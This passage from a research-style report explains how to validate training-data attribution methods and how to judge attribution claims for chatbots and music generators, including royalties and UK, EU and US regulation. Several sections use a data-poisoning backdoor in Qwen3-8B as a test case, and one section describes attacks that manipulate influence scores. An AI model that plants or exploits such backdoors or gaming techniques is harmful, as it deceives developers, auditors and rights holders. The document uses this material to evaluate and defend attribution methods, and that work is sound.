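### Remove the top-ranked sources and measure again

Finding the poison is not quite the same as finding the cause of the behaviour. Li and colleagues therefore removed each ranking's top 500 examples, a tenth of the data, and trained Qwen3-8B again:

| Ranking | Share of the poison removed | Attack success after retraining |
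|---|---|---|
| TracIn, answer's logit | 84% | 5.3% |
| TracIn, answer's margin | 75% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, loss over the response | 50% | 56.3% |
| Similarity | 49% | 56.8% |
| Product of gradients, answer's logit | 22% | 79.5% |
| TRAK, answer's logit | 20% | 81.1% |
| Random choice | 11% | 80.9% |
| All 500 poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

TracIn with the answer's logit passes this test easily. Removing the examples it selected hardly changed accuracy on ordinary questions, so the removal did not simply damage the model. Removing the same number of examples at random had no effect on the attack. These results are strong evidence that the selected group caused the behaviour, but they don't show that TracIn ranked the examples within the group correctly.

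A failed removal test is harder to interpret. Removing the examples selected by the product of gradients took out about 110 poisoned examples, but the attack worked as well as before because some 390 remained. Those 110 were as much a part of the cause as the others. If removing a top-ranked source changes nothing, an auditor should look for duplicates and remove them too before concluding that the source was irrelevant. Tailor and colleagues warn that selecting examples by their individual scores tends to over-count near-duplicates, which makes this outcome more likely.

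A score can also pass by chance. A ranking from LESS, a gradient method, removed only 11% of the poison, about the same as random choice. Yet the attack's average success fell to 62.0%, with a spread of 29 percentage points across three training runs. This could happen if the attack largely failed in one run and worked normally in the other two. Someone who had retrained only once and happened to get that run would have wrongly credited LESS with finding the poison.

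Results from small removals are especially unreliable. In the test with mislabelled photographs, removing the top 1% and retraining lowered accuracy for every method. Removing 10% raised accuracy by 3.2 points when the examples were chosen by TracIn with the logit, and lowered it by 1.7 points when they were chosen at random.

The test also has to make the change that the claim describes. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data. It compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same selected examples. A developer who plans to correct a faulty document needs to test the correction, since deleting the document could have a different effect.

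### Predict the effect of random removals

A removal test checks only the top of a ranking. Quirke and colleagues compared MAGIC with other methods using a test that also covers the rest, because it retrains the model on many random subsets of the data. As Deng and colleagues explain, the prediction for each subset is the sum of the scores of the sources it contains. The rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

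Suppose that sources A, B, C and D have scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and that an auditor trains on four pairs:

| Sources in the training data | Sum of the scores | Measured probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 6 | 0.70 |
| B and D | 4 | 0.40 |
| C and D | 3 | 0.30 |

The scores rank the first two rows in the wrong order and the others correctly, so the rank correlation is 0.8. The error might arise because A and B state the same fact, so adding their scores counts it twice.

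If the auditor multiplied every score by 1,000, the correlation would still be 0.8. Deng and colleagues point out that a rank correlation can be high even when the estimated effects are much larger or smaller than the true ones. A good LDS is therefore evidence about which sources matter more, but not that A contributed 40%.

A low LDS can have several causes besides useless scores. Each source's score may be accurate even though the scores don't sum to the sources' joint effect. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two sets of sources can have the same individual scores but different joint effects, and that LDS can't distinguish them because it tests only sums. The formula may also describe a different training procedure from the one the developer used. According to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), the most important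 mismatch is in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Many formulas assume a simpler rule than the real one. Correcting this mismatch improved the correlation with measured influence by between 10% and more than 300% in four settings, the largest of which used a model with a billion parameters.

The correlation also depends on how much data is removed. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), the paper on SOURCE, reports that it dropped sharply for every method when the retrained models lacked only one example, probably in large part because of noise. Deng and colleagues cite research in which models trained without one example were often indistinguishable from the original, even after averaging over several runs. A company that reports a good LDS from subsets missing half the data has therefore not shown that its scores work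 for a single article.

### Plant a source with a known effect

With ordinary training data, nobody knows the correct attribution in advance. Planting a source in the data provides a known answer, as the *DataDignity* tests do with invented encyclopedia articles. The backdoor experiment shows what a good test of this kind needs.

A test that uses a planted source must confirm that the source had an effect. Li and colleagues did this by removing all the poisoned examples, which cut the attack's success rate to 5.0%. The test also needs decoys, which are harmless examples that resemble the poisoned ones. Without them, nobody would have noticed that the examples selected by similarity were chosen partly for their wording.

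A useful control is to apply the method to a different behaviour. When Li and colleagues used TracIn to explain the right answer to a triggered question instead of the wrong one, its average precision at finding the poisoned examples fell from 0.872 to 0.061. This is below the 0.105 for random choice, which means the poisoned examples moved towards the bottom of the ranking. They belong there because they make the right answer less likely. A method that ranked them highly whatever behaviour it was applied to would be detecting unusual examples rather than explaining an answer.

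Planted facts are a milder intervention than backdoors and closer to everyday use. For models too large to retrain many times, Quirke and colleagues provide a generator of synthetic facts and a test of whether a method retrieves training statements that logically entail a given fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) likewise evaluates scores by whether they trace a fact to its training source. Such tests are easy to run, but they can reward methods that only find corroborating text, because a text search might find the right statement without any information about the model. If the fact is real, the model may also have known it before fine-tuning. One remedy that Deng and colleagues describe is to test only facts the model learned during fine-tuning.

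If a method misses a planted source with a confirmed effect, it will probably miss similar sources. Finding the planted source is less informative, because five hundred examples that all teach one strange rule are much easier to find than one news report among many about the same event.

### Randomise the model

In the 2018 paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a simpler check for heat maps that mark the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. They replaced the classifier's trained parameters with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and computed the maps again. Some methods produced nearly the same map as before, so their maps can't explain what the classifier learned, however sensible they look.

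To apply the check to text, an auditor would keep the answer fixed, randomise the model's parameters, and score the sources again. The rankings from OLMoTrace, or from a search with a separate embedding model, would stay the same because neither method uses the parameters of the model that wrote the answer. Such a ranking alone is therefore not evidence that a source contributed to the answer, but this doesn't matter to someone who only wants supporting documents.

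A score that changes when a model's internal numbers change is weak evidence that the score measures what is claimed. Almost any calculation that uses those numbers will give a different result when they change, even if the calculation is wrong.

A stricter test for training data uses a properly trained model whose training data excluded the source. A gradient method may still give the source a high score. This isn't necessarily an error, because the formula can estimate what adding the source would do. So a high score doesn't prove that the model trained on the source, which has to be shown separately from the developer's records.

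### Train again with a different seed

A seed is the number that sets a training run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as one draw from all the models that the same data could have produced with different seeds. A source's influence is the difference between the distribution for training with the source and the distribution for training without it.

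There is also more than one way to measure that difference. Suppose an answer has probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in three runs with an article, and 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in three runs without it. The average is 0.7 in both cases, so by that measure the article has no influence. But the range of probabilities is three times as wide without the article.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a case like this in a small artificial dataset. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions much less certain, and the second point ranked first when they compared whole distributions. They also found images of handwritten digits that their method predicted would change the variance a lot and the average very little, and retraining confirmed this.

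Random variation also means that small effects take many runs to detect. If the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing an article changes it by 0.01 on average, it would take about 200 runs with the article and 200 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error.

When a ranking changes with the seed, an auditor has to find out why. The scoring method may use random numbers, as TRAK does when it compresses gradients. Scoring the same model twice with different seeds shows how much this changes the ranking. If those two rankings agree but a newly trained model gives a different one, the two models may have depended on different sources. The original ranking might then be accurate for the deployed model but a poor predictor of what would happen if the developer retrained it.

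Published averages can hide variation across seeds. TracIn averages 0.481 when it uses the loss over the response, with a spread of 0.223 across three seeds. When it uses the answer's logit, it averages 0.872 with a spread of only 0.028. The stability of attention weights also depended on the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter found them surprisingly stable across seeds on one set of film reviews, but not for the patients without diabetes.

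### Try to game the score

All the checks so far assume that nobody is trying to distort the result. If scores determine payments, both the company that trains the model and the people who supply the data may have a reason to distort it.

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, show how a dishonest company could adjust a model's parameters to give a chosen training example a high influence score, while leaving the training data alone and calculating the scores correctly. In tests on three image datasets, they picked 50 training images at random from each and tried to move them, one at a time, to first place in the ranking. They succeeded with 64–88% of the images while keeping the model's accuracy within three percentage points of the original. The highest success rate overall was 94%, but accuracy fell by 5.4 points.

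The models were simple linear classifiers that used features from a larger network, so the success rates may not carry over to a language model. Yadav and colleagues also proved that some examples have scores that no choice of parameters can change.

When a company manipulates training, the influence scores are correct for the manipulated model, so an auditor needs access to the training process or its logs to detect the manipulation. Yadav and colleagues show that if a company instead invented its scores, an auditor could detect this by submitting test cases, because real influence scores follow a mathematical pattern.

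Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied dishonest suppliers of training data. They considered a developer that periodically updates its model and pays a fixed amount for each of the training examples that rank highest for each test case. A supplier makes tiny changes to real data before contributing it. One attack requires guessing what the rest of the training data looks like. The other needs only the existing model's predictions, and changes each example until the model performs poorly on it. The second attack works because many attribution methods give high scores to outliers.

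In tests on image classification and text generation, the attack based on outliers raised the supplier's payment to between 185% and 643% of the honest amount. A supplier who would have earned 2% of the total could earn up to about 13%. The extra money would come from honest suppliers, since the total stays the same.

An auditor can run a modest version of this test by making small changes to a few sources, such as rewording a sentence, and rescoring them. If a source's rank jumps even though its content is essentially the same, the score is a poor basis for payment, though it might still be useful to a developer who is looking for faulty data and has no reason to cheat. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) reports that the literature rarely considers participants who manipulate scores strategically.

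### What is affordable for a large model

The cost of these checks depends mostly on where the source is:

| Check | Passage in a prompt | Fine-tuning data | Original training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove top-ranked sources | One run of the model per test | A few fine-tuning runs | A few complete training runs |
| Predict random removals | Dozens of runs | 100 or more fine-tuning runs | 100 or more complete training runs |
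| Plant a source | A few runs | One fine-tuning run, and more to confirm the effect | Feasible only if the developer plants it before training |
| Randomise the model | Score the passages again | Score the data again | Score the data again, or a sample of it |
| Change the seed | Repeat any random steps in the scoring | Several fine-tuning runs | Several complete training runs |
| Game the score | Score edited passages | Fine-tune on altered data | Train on altered data |

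A company has little excuse for skipping the removal tests on passages in a prompt, or on parts inside a model that researchers can patch directly.

A university group can test scores for fine-tuning data by retraining the model. The removal results for Qwen3-8B required 66 fine-tuning runs on top of the originals, covering 22 selections of examples with three seeds each. These runs took fairly little compute because the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) reports LDS results from 100 subsets, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. *dattri-LLM* (2026) compares scores for OLMo-3-7B with leave-one-out results that keep the rest of the training run fixed. This avoids much of the noise between seeds, but the results apply only to that run.

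Researchers are unlikely to train a leading commercial model a hundred times to check a score, so they often use a substitute called tail-patching, which Deng and colleagues describe. It trains the model for one more step on a top-ranked source and measures how much more likely the answer becomes. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) computed influence scores for a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. They evaluated those scores by tail-patching, and compared scores with actual retraining on GPT-2 small, which is more than 500 times smaller.

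Tail-patching measures the effect of one further training step. In the clothing classifier, that effect was nearly unrelated to the effect of letting the parameters settle again. Like similarity, tail-patching can also give a high score to a page written after the original training ended. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked its tail-patch results by retraining from scratch without the top 20, 50 or 100 examples. The retraining supported the results, but it covered only four generated texts and a fairly small model, for which 100 examples were 0.6% of the training set.

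Testing the method on a smaller or similar model is reasonable, but the result may not carry over. TracIn with the answer's logit found the backdoor's poisoned examples with an average precision of 0.872 in Qwen3-8B and 0.855 in Gemma-2-9B-it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of about the same size, its average precision was only 0.464, below the 0.626 for similarity. The attack also succeeded less often in that model (49.0% of the time), which may explain part of the drop.

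Without retraining a large model, an auditor can still establish that a source was in the training data, that the score depends on the trained parameters, and that the method finds planted sources in models small enough to test. But the auditor can't test the central counterfactual, whether the model would have answered differently if its developer had left the source out from the start. The auditor also can't tell how much the answer would have varied between training runs on the same data, or whether the scores of a publisher's thousand articles add up to the effect of removing them all.

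## Writing and judging an audit claim

An audit claim is a statement about a system that a third party will rely on and that evidence could show to be false. For example, anyone who has both texts can check the claim "The assistant's answer gives the same cause for the bridge closure as the Gazette's article." "Our assistant respects quality journalism" is not an audit claim, because no test result would contradict it.

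The wording of a claim determines what evidence it needs:

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that can't, on its own | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is supported by this page" | Checking each statement in the answer against the page | Ablation, gradients, attention weights, embedding similarity | The answer and the page |
| "The answer would have changed without it" (page in the prompt) | Deleting the page and rerunning the model | Support, similarity, a citation, raw attention weights | The full prompt and a way to rerun the same model |
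| "The answer would have changed without it" (page in the training data) | Retraining without the page, or an estimate tested against retraining | Support, similarity, the effect of one further training step | The training data and procedure, and enough compute to retrain; also the weights for gradient estimates |
| "This work was in the training set" | The developer's records, or a long word-for-word copy that did not come from the prompt | Resemblance, a high influence score | The training data; for a copy, the output and the full prompt |
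| "This work accounts for 12% of the output" | A measured quantity with a stated total and a rule for shared credit | A similarity score or a rank | The output and sources for a share of its statements; reruns or retraining for a share of an effect |
| "No protected work influenced the output" | Complete records showing that no protected work was in the training data or the prompt | A low score, or a search that finds nothing | All the training data, the rights in each work, and the full prompt |

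### What outsiders can check

A publisher can check without the developer's help whether a page supports a chatbot's answer. The publisher should save dated copies of both, because web pages change and the chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day.

To test whether an answer would have changed without a page, someone has to rerun the system without it. A developer can do this quickly for a retrieved page, but users of an ordinary chatbot usually can't control which pages it retrieves. For a training page, an outsider needs both the training data and the weights, and has to retrain at least a smaller model to check the accuracy of the gradient scores.

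Limited access can also change what a product measures. According to Complete Music Update, Sony's attribution technology compares generated music with existing music when the developer doesn't cooperate. That comparison can support only a claim about resemblance, so a rights holder needs to know whether the developer cooperated.

If a developer won't disclose a model's training data, outsiders sometimes use a membership inference attack to try to determine from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular item. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* investigates whether this is feasible for open-source music and audio generators. Such a test needs a known false alarm rate. If it wrongly flags 1% of unused recordings, a record label that submits 10,000 unused recordings will get about 100 false matches.

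*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that influence scores could help show "access" in copyright cases. But a gradient method can give a high score to a work the model never trained on, so training records would be better evidence.

When a model closely copies existing works, an auditor can identify those works and what the model reproduced from them, without calculating how much each work influenced the output. For example, in July 2026 a Munich court held that the music generator Suno had memorised six works and infringed copyright by reproducing them. Kim and colleagues cite the judgment, which is not yet final.

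### Why a low score can't show that there was no influence

A company might say that no protected work influenced a song because its software found no match. The strength of that evidence depends on the software. Kim and colleagues used four programs to search for copies of training music in 994 instrumental parts generated by MixAudio. Three members of the team listened to the 171 parts that at least one program flagged, and they confirmed copying in 32. musicDNA, which belongs to the company behind MixAudio, flagged 29 of the 32, and CLEWS, which also compares compositions, flagged 22. CLAP, a general-purpose audio encoder, flagged one. A test based on exact matches between audio tokens, like one used in an earlier audit of the generator MusicGen, found none.

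In 31 of the 32 cases, the copied recording was a duplicate of the one that supplied the prompt, so the copying might have come from the prompt. The input record already listed the rights holder in those cases. In the remaining case, the input record did not account for the copy. That copy recurred in all eight attempts with the original prompt and context but in none of the eight without the context, so an auditor who tested only without the context would have missed it.

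A search that finds nothing can still support a limited claim. Let p be the proportion of outputs that contain copying, r the proportion of copies that the software detects, and n the number of outputs tested. If the outputs are independent, the chance of finding nothing is:

(1 − p × r)ⁿ

The chance of finding no copying falls to 5% when p × r is about 3/n, so an auditor who finds none can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/(n × r). For 1,000 outputs, musicDNA's detection rate of 29 in 32 gives an upper limit of 0.33%, and CLAP's rate of 1 in 32 gives 9.6%. Even if 5% of the outputs contained copying, a search with CLAP would find none about one time in five.

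Both limits are probably too optimistic. Kim and colleagues could calculate detection rates only for copies that at least one of the four programs had flagged, and all four may have missed others. They also did not check bass or drum parts. The same audit could miss copying in a different set of outputs.

A low influence score also doesn't show that a work had no influence. As with attribution decay, removing any one of a thousand works can have almost no effect, even though the model couldn't have produced the output if all of them were removed. The scoring method may be inaccurate too, so a work that did influence the output can get a score near zero.

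The claim that no protected work influenced an output therefore has to rest on records. A developer could support it if the model was trained only on music whose copyright had expired, somebody had checked the rights in each recording as well as each composition, and the user had not supplied a protected song. A developer that trained on protected music can say that a particular search found no copies, but not that the music had no influence. Finding no copies also does not give a songwriter legal permission to release the track, and the blog Musicologize warns against assuming that it does.

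### What the percentage is a percentage of

A claim that gives a song's influence as a percentage should state what total it uses, and that total is hard to define because some influence scores are negative. Suppose three songs have scores of 6, 5 and −1 for a generated track. A positive score means that the song made the track more likely. The first song's share is 60% of the net total (6 out of 10), 55% of the positive scores (6 out of 11), or 50% of the total if the minus sign is ignored (6 out of 12). Deng and colleagues found signs that some training pieces with a strong negative influence sound similar to the generated music, so a payment scheme can't dismiss negative scores as rare exceptions.

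A scheme also needs a rule for turning scores into shares. Suppose the top three songs have scores of 50, 30 and 20, and only these three get paid. An equal split gives each song 33%, and a proportional split gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Weighting each song by one divided by its rank gives them 55%, 27% and 18%.

Deng and colleagues simulated these three rules for 500 generated pieces and 28,000 training pieces. The table shows the share of all payments that went to the best-paid 1% of training pieces, depending on how many pieces got paid for each output:

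| Rule | Top 1 paid | Top 10 paid | Top 100 paid | Top 500 paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 59.6% | 13.0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| In proportion to the score | 59.6% | 14.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| By rank | 59.6% | 22.7% | 13.7% | 10.8% |

The influence scores were the same throughout. If a company tells a composer that a piece "accounts for 12%" of a track, the composer needs to know which pieces the company split the money among and by what rule, as well as how it measured influence.

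Part of a score may have little to do with the particular track. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* splits each score into a part common to all outputs, a part shared by a group of outputs, and a remainder specific to one output. Suppose a song scores 4 for a certain track, and averages 3 over all tracks and 3.5 over that track's group. The common part is 3, the group part is 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 is specific to the track.

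The researchers applied this to four music generators and found that the size of the common part varied greatly with the scoring method. For the larger InspireMusic model, the common part made up 65.1% of the variation in TracIn's scores (measured by their squares), but only 3.6% in the scores from the main version of TRAK. Only 17.6% of the variation in TracIn's scores was specific to one output. Royalties based on the TracIn scores would send much of the money to the same recordings regardless of what the user generated.

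Further tests suggest that the common part reflects a real effect rather than an error. The researchers removed the 10% of training clips with the highest common scores and fine-tuned the models again. In every model, and with both scoring methods tested this way, the outputs as a whole became less likely than after removing a random 10%. The difference was small, between about 0.001 and 0.019 in log-likelihood per token. These clips seem to help the model in general. The scores can't settle whether it would be fairer to pay the clips' owners something for every track or a single amount for training.

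### A template for a defensible statement

An attribution statement should contain seven things:

1. Output: the exact text or file, with the date, the prompt and the version of the model.
2. Source pool: the collection that the software searched or the documents it could remove, including any known gaps.
3. Measure: what the auditor computed, in words that describe an operation.
4. Baseline: the result for comparable sources that should have no special connection to the output.
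5. Validation result: how the method did on cases with a known answer.
6. Error: the uncertainty in the result, and how often the method fails.
7. Scope: the cases that the result covers, and the stronger claims that it doesn't support.

A high score can mislead if it is reported without the baseline. Kim and colleagues measured how closely each generated part matched the style of its own prompt. On one collection of songs, ACE-Step scored 0.65 and MixAudio scored 0.58, but ACE-Step's parts also scored higher against unrelated prompts, at 0.26 compared with 0.12. After subtracting these baselines, MixAudio is ahead by 0.46 to 0.39.

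Suppose a company announces: "Our attribution engine shows that the Gazette's article had a 12% influence on the assistant's answer about the harbour bridge." The rewritten versions below use invented figures. If the company had used embedding similarity, it could write:

> On 4 March, version 3 of the assistant answered the question "Why did the harbour bridge close?" The auditor compared the answer with 2.1 million articles in a licensed news archive, using cosine similarity between embeddings. The Gazette's article of 3 February ranked first, with a score of 0.91. For 500 unrelated answers, the median similarity to this article was 0.42. In a test with 200 answers written from known articles, the search ranked the source article first in 140 cases (70%, 95% confidence interval 64% to 76%). The archive omits several newspapers that covered the closure. The score measures resemblance and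 does not show that the assistant used the article or trained on it.

The 12% is gone because it did not measure influence. In this example, the company divided the article's score, 0.91, by 7.58, the total for the nine articles on its results page. With twenty articles on the page, the same article's "influence" might have been about 6%.

If the assistant had retrieved the article and the company had removed it from the prompt, it could write:

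> On 4 March, version 3 of the assistant received the question "Why did the harbour bridge close?" with five retrieved documents, including the Gazette's article. The auditor ran the model 100 times with all five documents and 100 times without the article, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The model named corrosion as the cause in 90 runs with the article and 60 without it, a drop of 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19 to 41). When the auditor instead removed an unrelated document of similar length, the model named corrosion in 88 runs. In 50 test prompts where only one document contained the answer, the method identified that document 49 times. A second retrieved document also mentions corrosion, and with both it and the article removed, the model named corrosion in 15 runs. These results apply to this question, model version and set of documents. They do not measure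 the effect of training data or show that a particular share of the answer came from the article.

The second statement supports a causal claim. Removing both documents shows a dependence that removing the article alone would have understated. The Gazette could reasonably use the 30-point drop in a negotiation, but the drop doesn't measure a percentage of influence, so it can't be read as a 30% share of the answer.

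A short notice on a chatbot's screen doesn't have room for all of this. "This article closely resembles the answer" or "The answer often changed when we removed this article" would be enough there, with a link to the full statement.

### Dividing royalties

STIM, the Swedish royalty collector, offers AI music companies a licence that depends on attribution, even though STIM doubts whether the method works well enough. According to its FAQ, STIM divides the money for training equally among all the works in the licence. Money for generated music should go to the works that influenced each output, so the AI company has to hire an attribution provider such as Sureel. At first, the company must submit the provider's analyses every month so that STIM can evaluate the technology.

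STIM calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method". If it doesn't provide a reliable basis for payment, STIM will distribute the money according to how the AI service used the works in its training data. This is sensible because songwriters can get paid while the testing continues. But the FAQ doesn't specify what counts as reliable. STIM could set a standard in advance, for example by requiring a provider's scores to predict the results of retraining a small model and to stay stable under inaudible changes to the recordings.

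The announcement of the licence made a stronger claim. *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of royalty collectors, says that Sureel's technology makes it possible to trace each output back to human-created work. It also describes the technology as neutral and third-party, which is harder to defend now that Warner has agreed to buy Sureel. A songwriter who read only the announcement would have little reason to expect a fallback. *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* reported that the licence was too new for there to be any examples of payments.

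Deng and colleagues propose a system much like STIM's plan for outputs. They would multiply a training piece's estimated influence on a generated track by the track's revenue. They base the system on YouTube's Content ID, which detects copyrighted music in videos and directs revenue to its owners. That music is actually in the video, whereas a generated track may contain no recognisable part of the pieces that influenced it.

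Researchers tested influence estimates for two music models by retraining the models without random subsets of the training data. The scores from TRAK and a similar gradient method, LoGra, had rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.41 with the measured effects. On the larger dataset, three measures of musical similarity had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.07. The researchers also removed pieces that had high influence scores but did not sound like a generated piece. The retrained model predicted that generated piece less well than models retrained after random removals. Payments based only on similarity would have excluded the owners of the removed high-influence pieces.

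This is good evidence against using similarity as a substitute for causal influence. It is weaker evidence for basing payments on the scores, which Deng and colleagues call a faithful approximation. With a correlation of 0.41, the scores still rank many sets of works in the wrong order, and the test doesn't check the figure for any single song.

In *Attribution-by-design*, Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) instead propose paying for works that a system uses as inputs when it generates music. Users would choose specific songs to guide the output, and the system would record the choice, as in MixAudio. They argue that existing methods for tracing training influence give only uncertain estimates, whereas anyone with the records can verify which songs the user chose.

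A record of inputs still needs testing, because a model may not use everything it is given. ACE-Step followed the timbre of its prompt but largely ignored the harmony of its context, so a songwriter could get paid for harmony that the system did not use. Payments based on the record would also leave out musicians whose work trained the model but whom no user selected. If users mostly choose famous songs, most of the money will go to their owners.

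The two approaches pay for different things, so a licence could combine them. It could pay every rights holder for training, as STIM already does, and add a payment when a user supplies a particular song. Nobody would then have to estimate how much each training song influenced each output. But a song with an unusually large effect on the model would earn no more for training than one with almost none. STIM argues elsewhere in its FAQ that payment should be proportional to a work's contribution, which an equal split does not achieve.

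### What the law asks for

In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority set rules for attribution in Google's AI search. Its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode, and to give users a clear way to open it. Google may take account of user experience, design and the diversity of sources. These duties began on 3 December 2026 and cover answers that people in the UK receive. The attribution duty doesn't extend to the Gemini assistant, although publishers can withhold their content from that too.

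The CMA originally planned to refer to content that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that such content was inherently difficult to identify, and said it might have to display dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. According to its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA dropped the phrase, accepting that it was ambiguous and posed technical challenges.

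The final rules still leave the meaning of accurate attribution open. The CMA wants users to be able to test whether an answer is true, which calls for corroborative attribution. It also wants them to understand which sources "informed" the answer, which calls for contributive attribution. A link to a page that confirms the answer but had no effect on it would serve only the first purpose.

Google therefore has considerable freedom to decide what its links mean, but it has to explain its approach. In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA expects Google to publish how it identifies content to attribute, how it monitors accuracy, and how publishers can report errors. Google can omit commercial information if disclosure might significantly harm its legitimate interests, but it must tell the CMA what it left out and why.

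The CMA doesn't require Google to publish an error rate. It removed a proposed reference to measures of factual accuracy, partly because Google's competitors would not have to publish theirs. If Google audits its compliance, it should give the CMA the methodology and results, according to the CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice*. Publishers will also receive counts of how often Google's AI features displayed their content and how often users clicked on it. These counts measure visibility, so a publisher can't use them to show that its articles changed the answers.

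The EU and California require developers to describe their training data, which is a different kind of disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the European Commission's 2025 template, they must name the main datasets and, for material collected from the web, generally the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. They don't have to list individual works. A newspaper that finds its domain in the summary has evidence that the developer collected something from its site, but not that a particular article was in the data. If the domain isn't listed, the developer may still have used the newspaper's articles.

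California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to provide a high-level summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system. The summary must cover matters such as the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they include copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. This summary also need not list individual works, and neither summary links sources to particular outputs.

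In the United States, a company that exaggerates what its attribution software can do may also break advertising law. The closest example is Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text. It also said that Workado had presented the tool as suitable for a wide range of writing, although its model was trained to classify academic text. An FTC order finalised in August 2025 requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence whenever it makes a claim about the effectiveness of its detection products.

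The order settled the FTC's allegations and binds only Workado, so it isn't a court precedent on attribution. But the FTC expects advertisers in general to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they publish them. A company that advertised "95% accurate attribution" after testing only whether its software could find near-identical songs would be taking a similar risk. The number might be correct for that test, but most customers would understand it as a claim about influence.

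### Whether strict wording would block useful tools

*Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026), an article from the US law firm Venable, argues that attribution need only be "fit-for-purpose". Music royalties already depend on samples, proxies, reporting thresholds and negotiated rules. If AI companies had to establish the exact influence of every song before paying anyone, musicians might wait indefinitely, so a rough payment now could be much better for them.

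This is a strong argument for paying on imperfect evidence, but it doesn't justify misdescribing that evidence. A royalty collector that samples radio broadcasts can measure the sample's error by comparing it with complete logs from a few stations. For a large music generator, the equivalent check is retraining the model without particular songs, which is rarely affordable. Rights holders therefore have less chance of noticing an error and need a clearer account of what the number measures.

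They can also agree to use a proxy. A contract could base payments on musical similarity, measured with a fixed encoder, and cap what any one song can earn. Nobody would have to prove causal influence, because the contract would contain no claim about it. Songwriters could judge whether the rule was fair and renegotiate if a better method became available.

Strict wording does have drawbacks. Testing a training attribution method against retraining requires compute and data that a small company may not have, and long caveats may put off customers who would find the tool useful. A rule that banned all unvalidated scores would favour large developers, which control the models and can afford the tests. It would be better to let the small company publish its results as "similar songs, not tested for influence". An editor looking for a possible source could still follow them up, while a royalty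 collector would know to ask for more evidence before using them to divide royalties.
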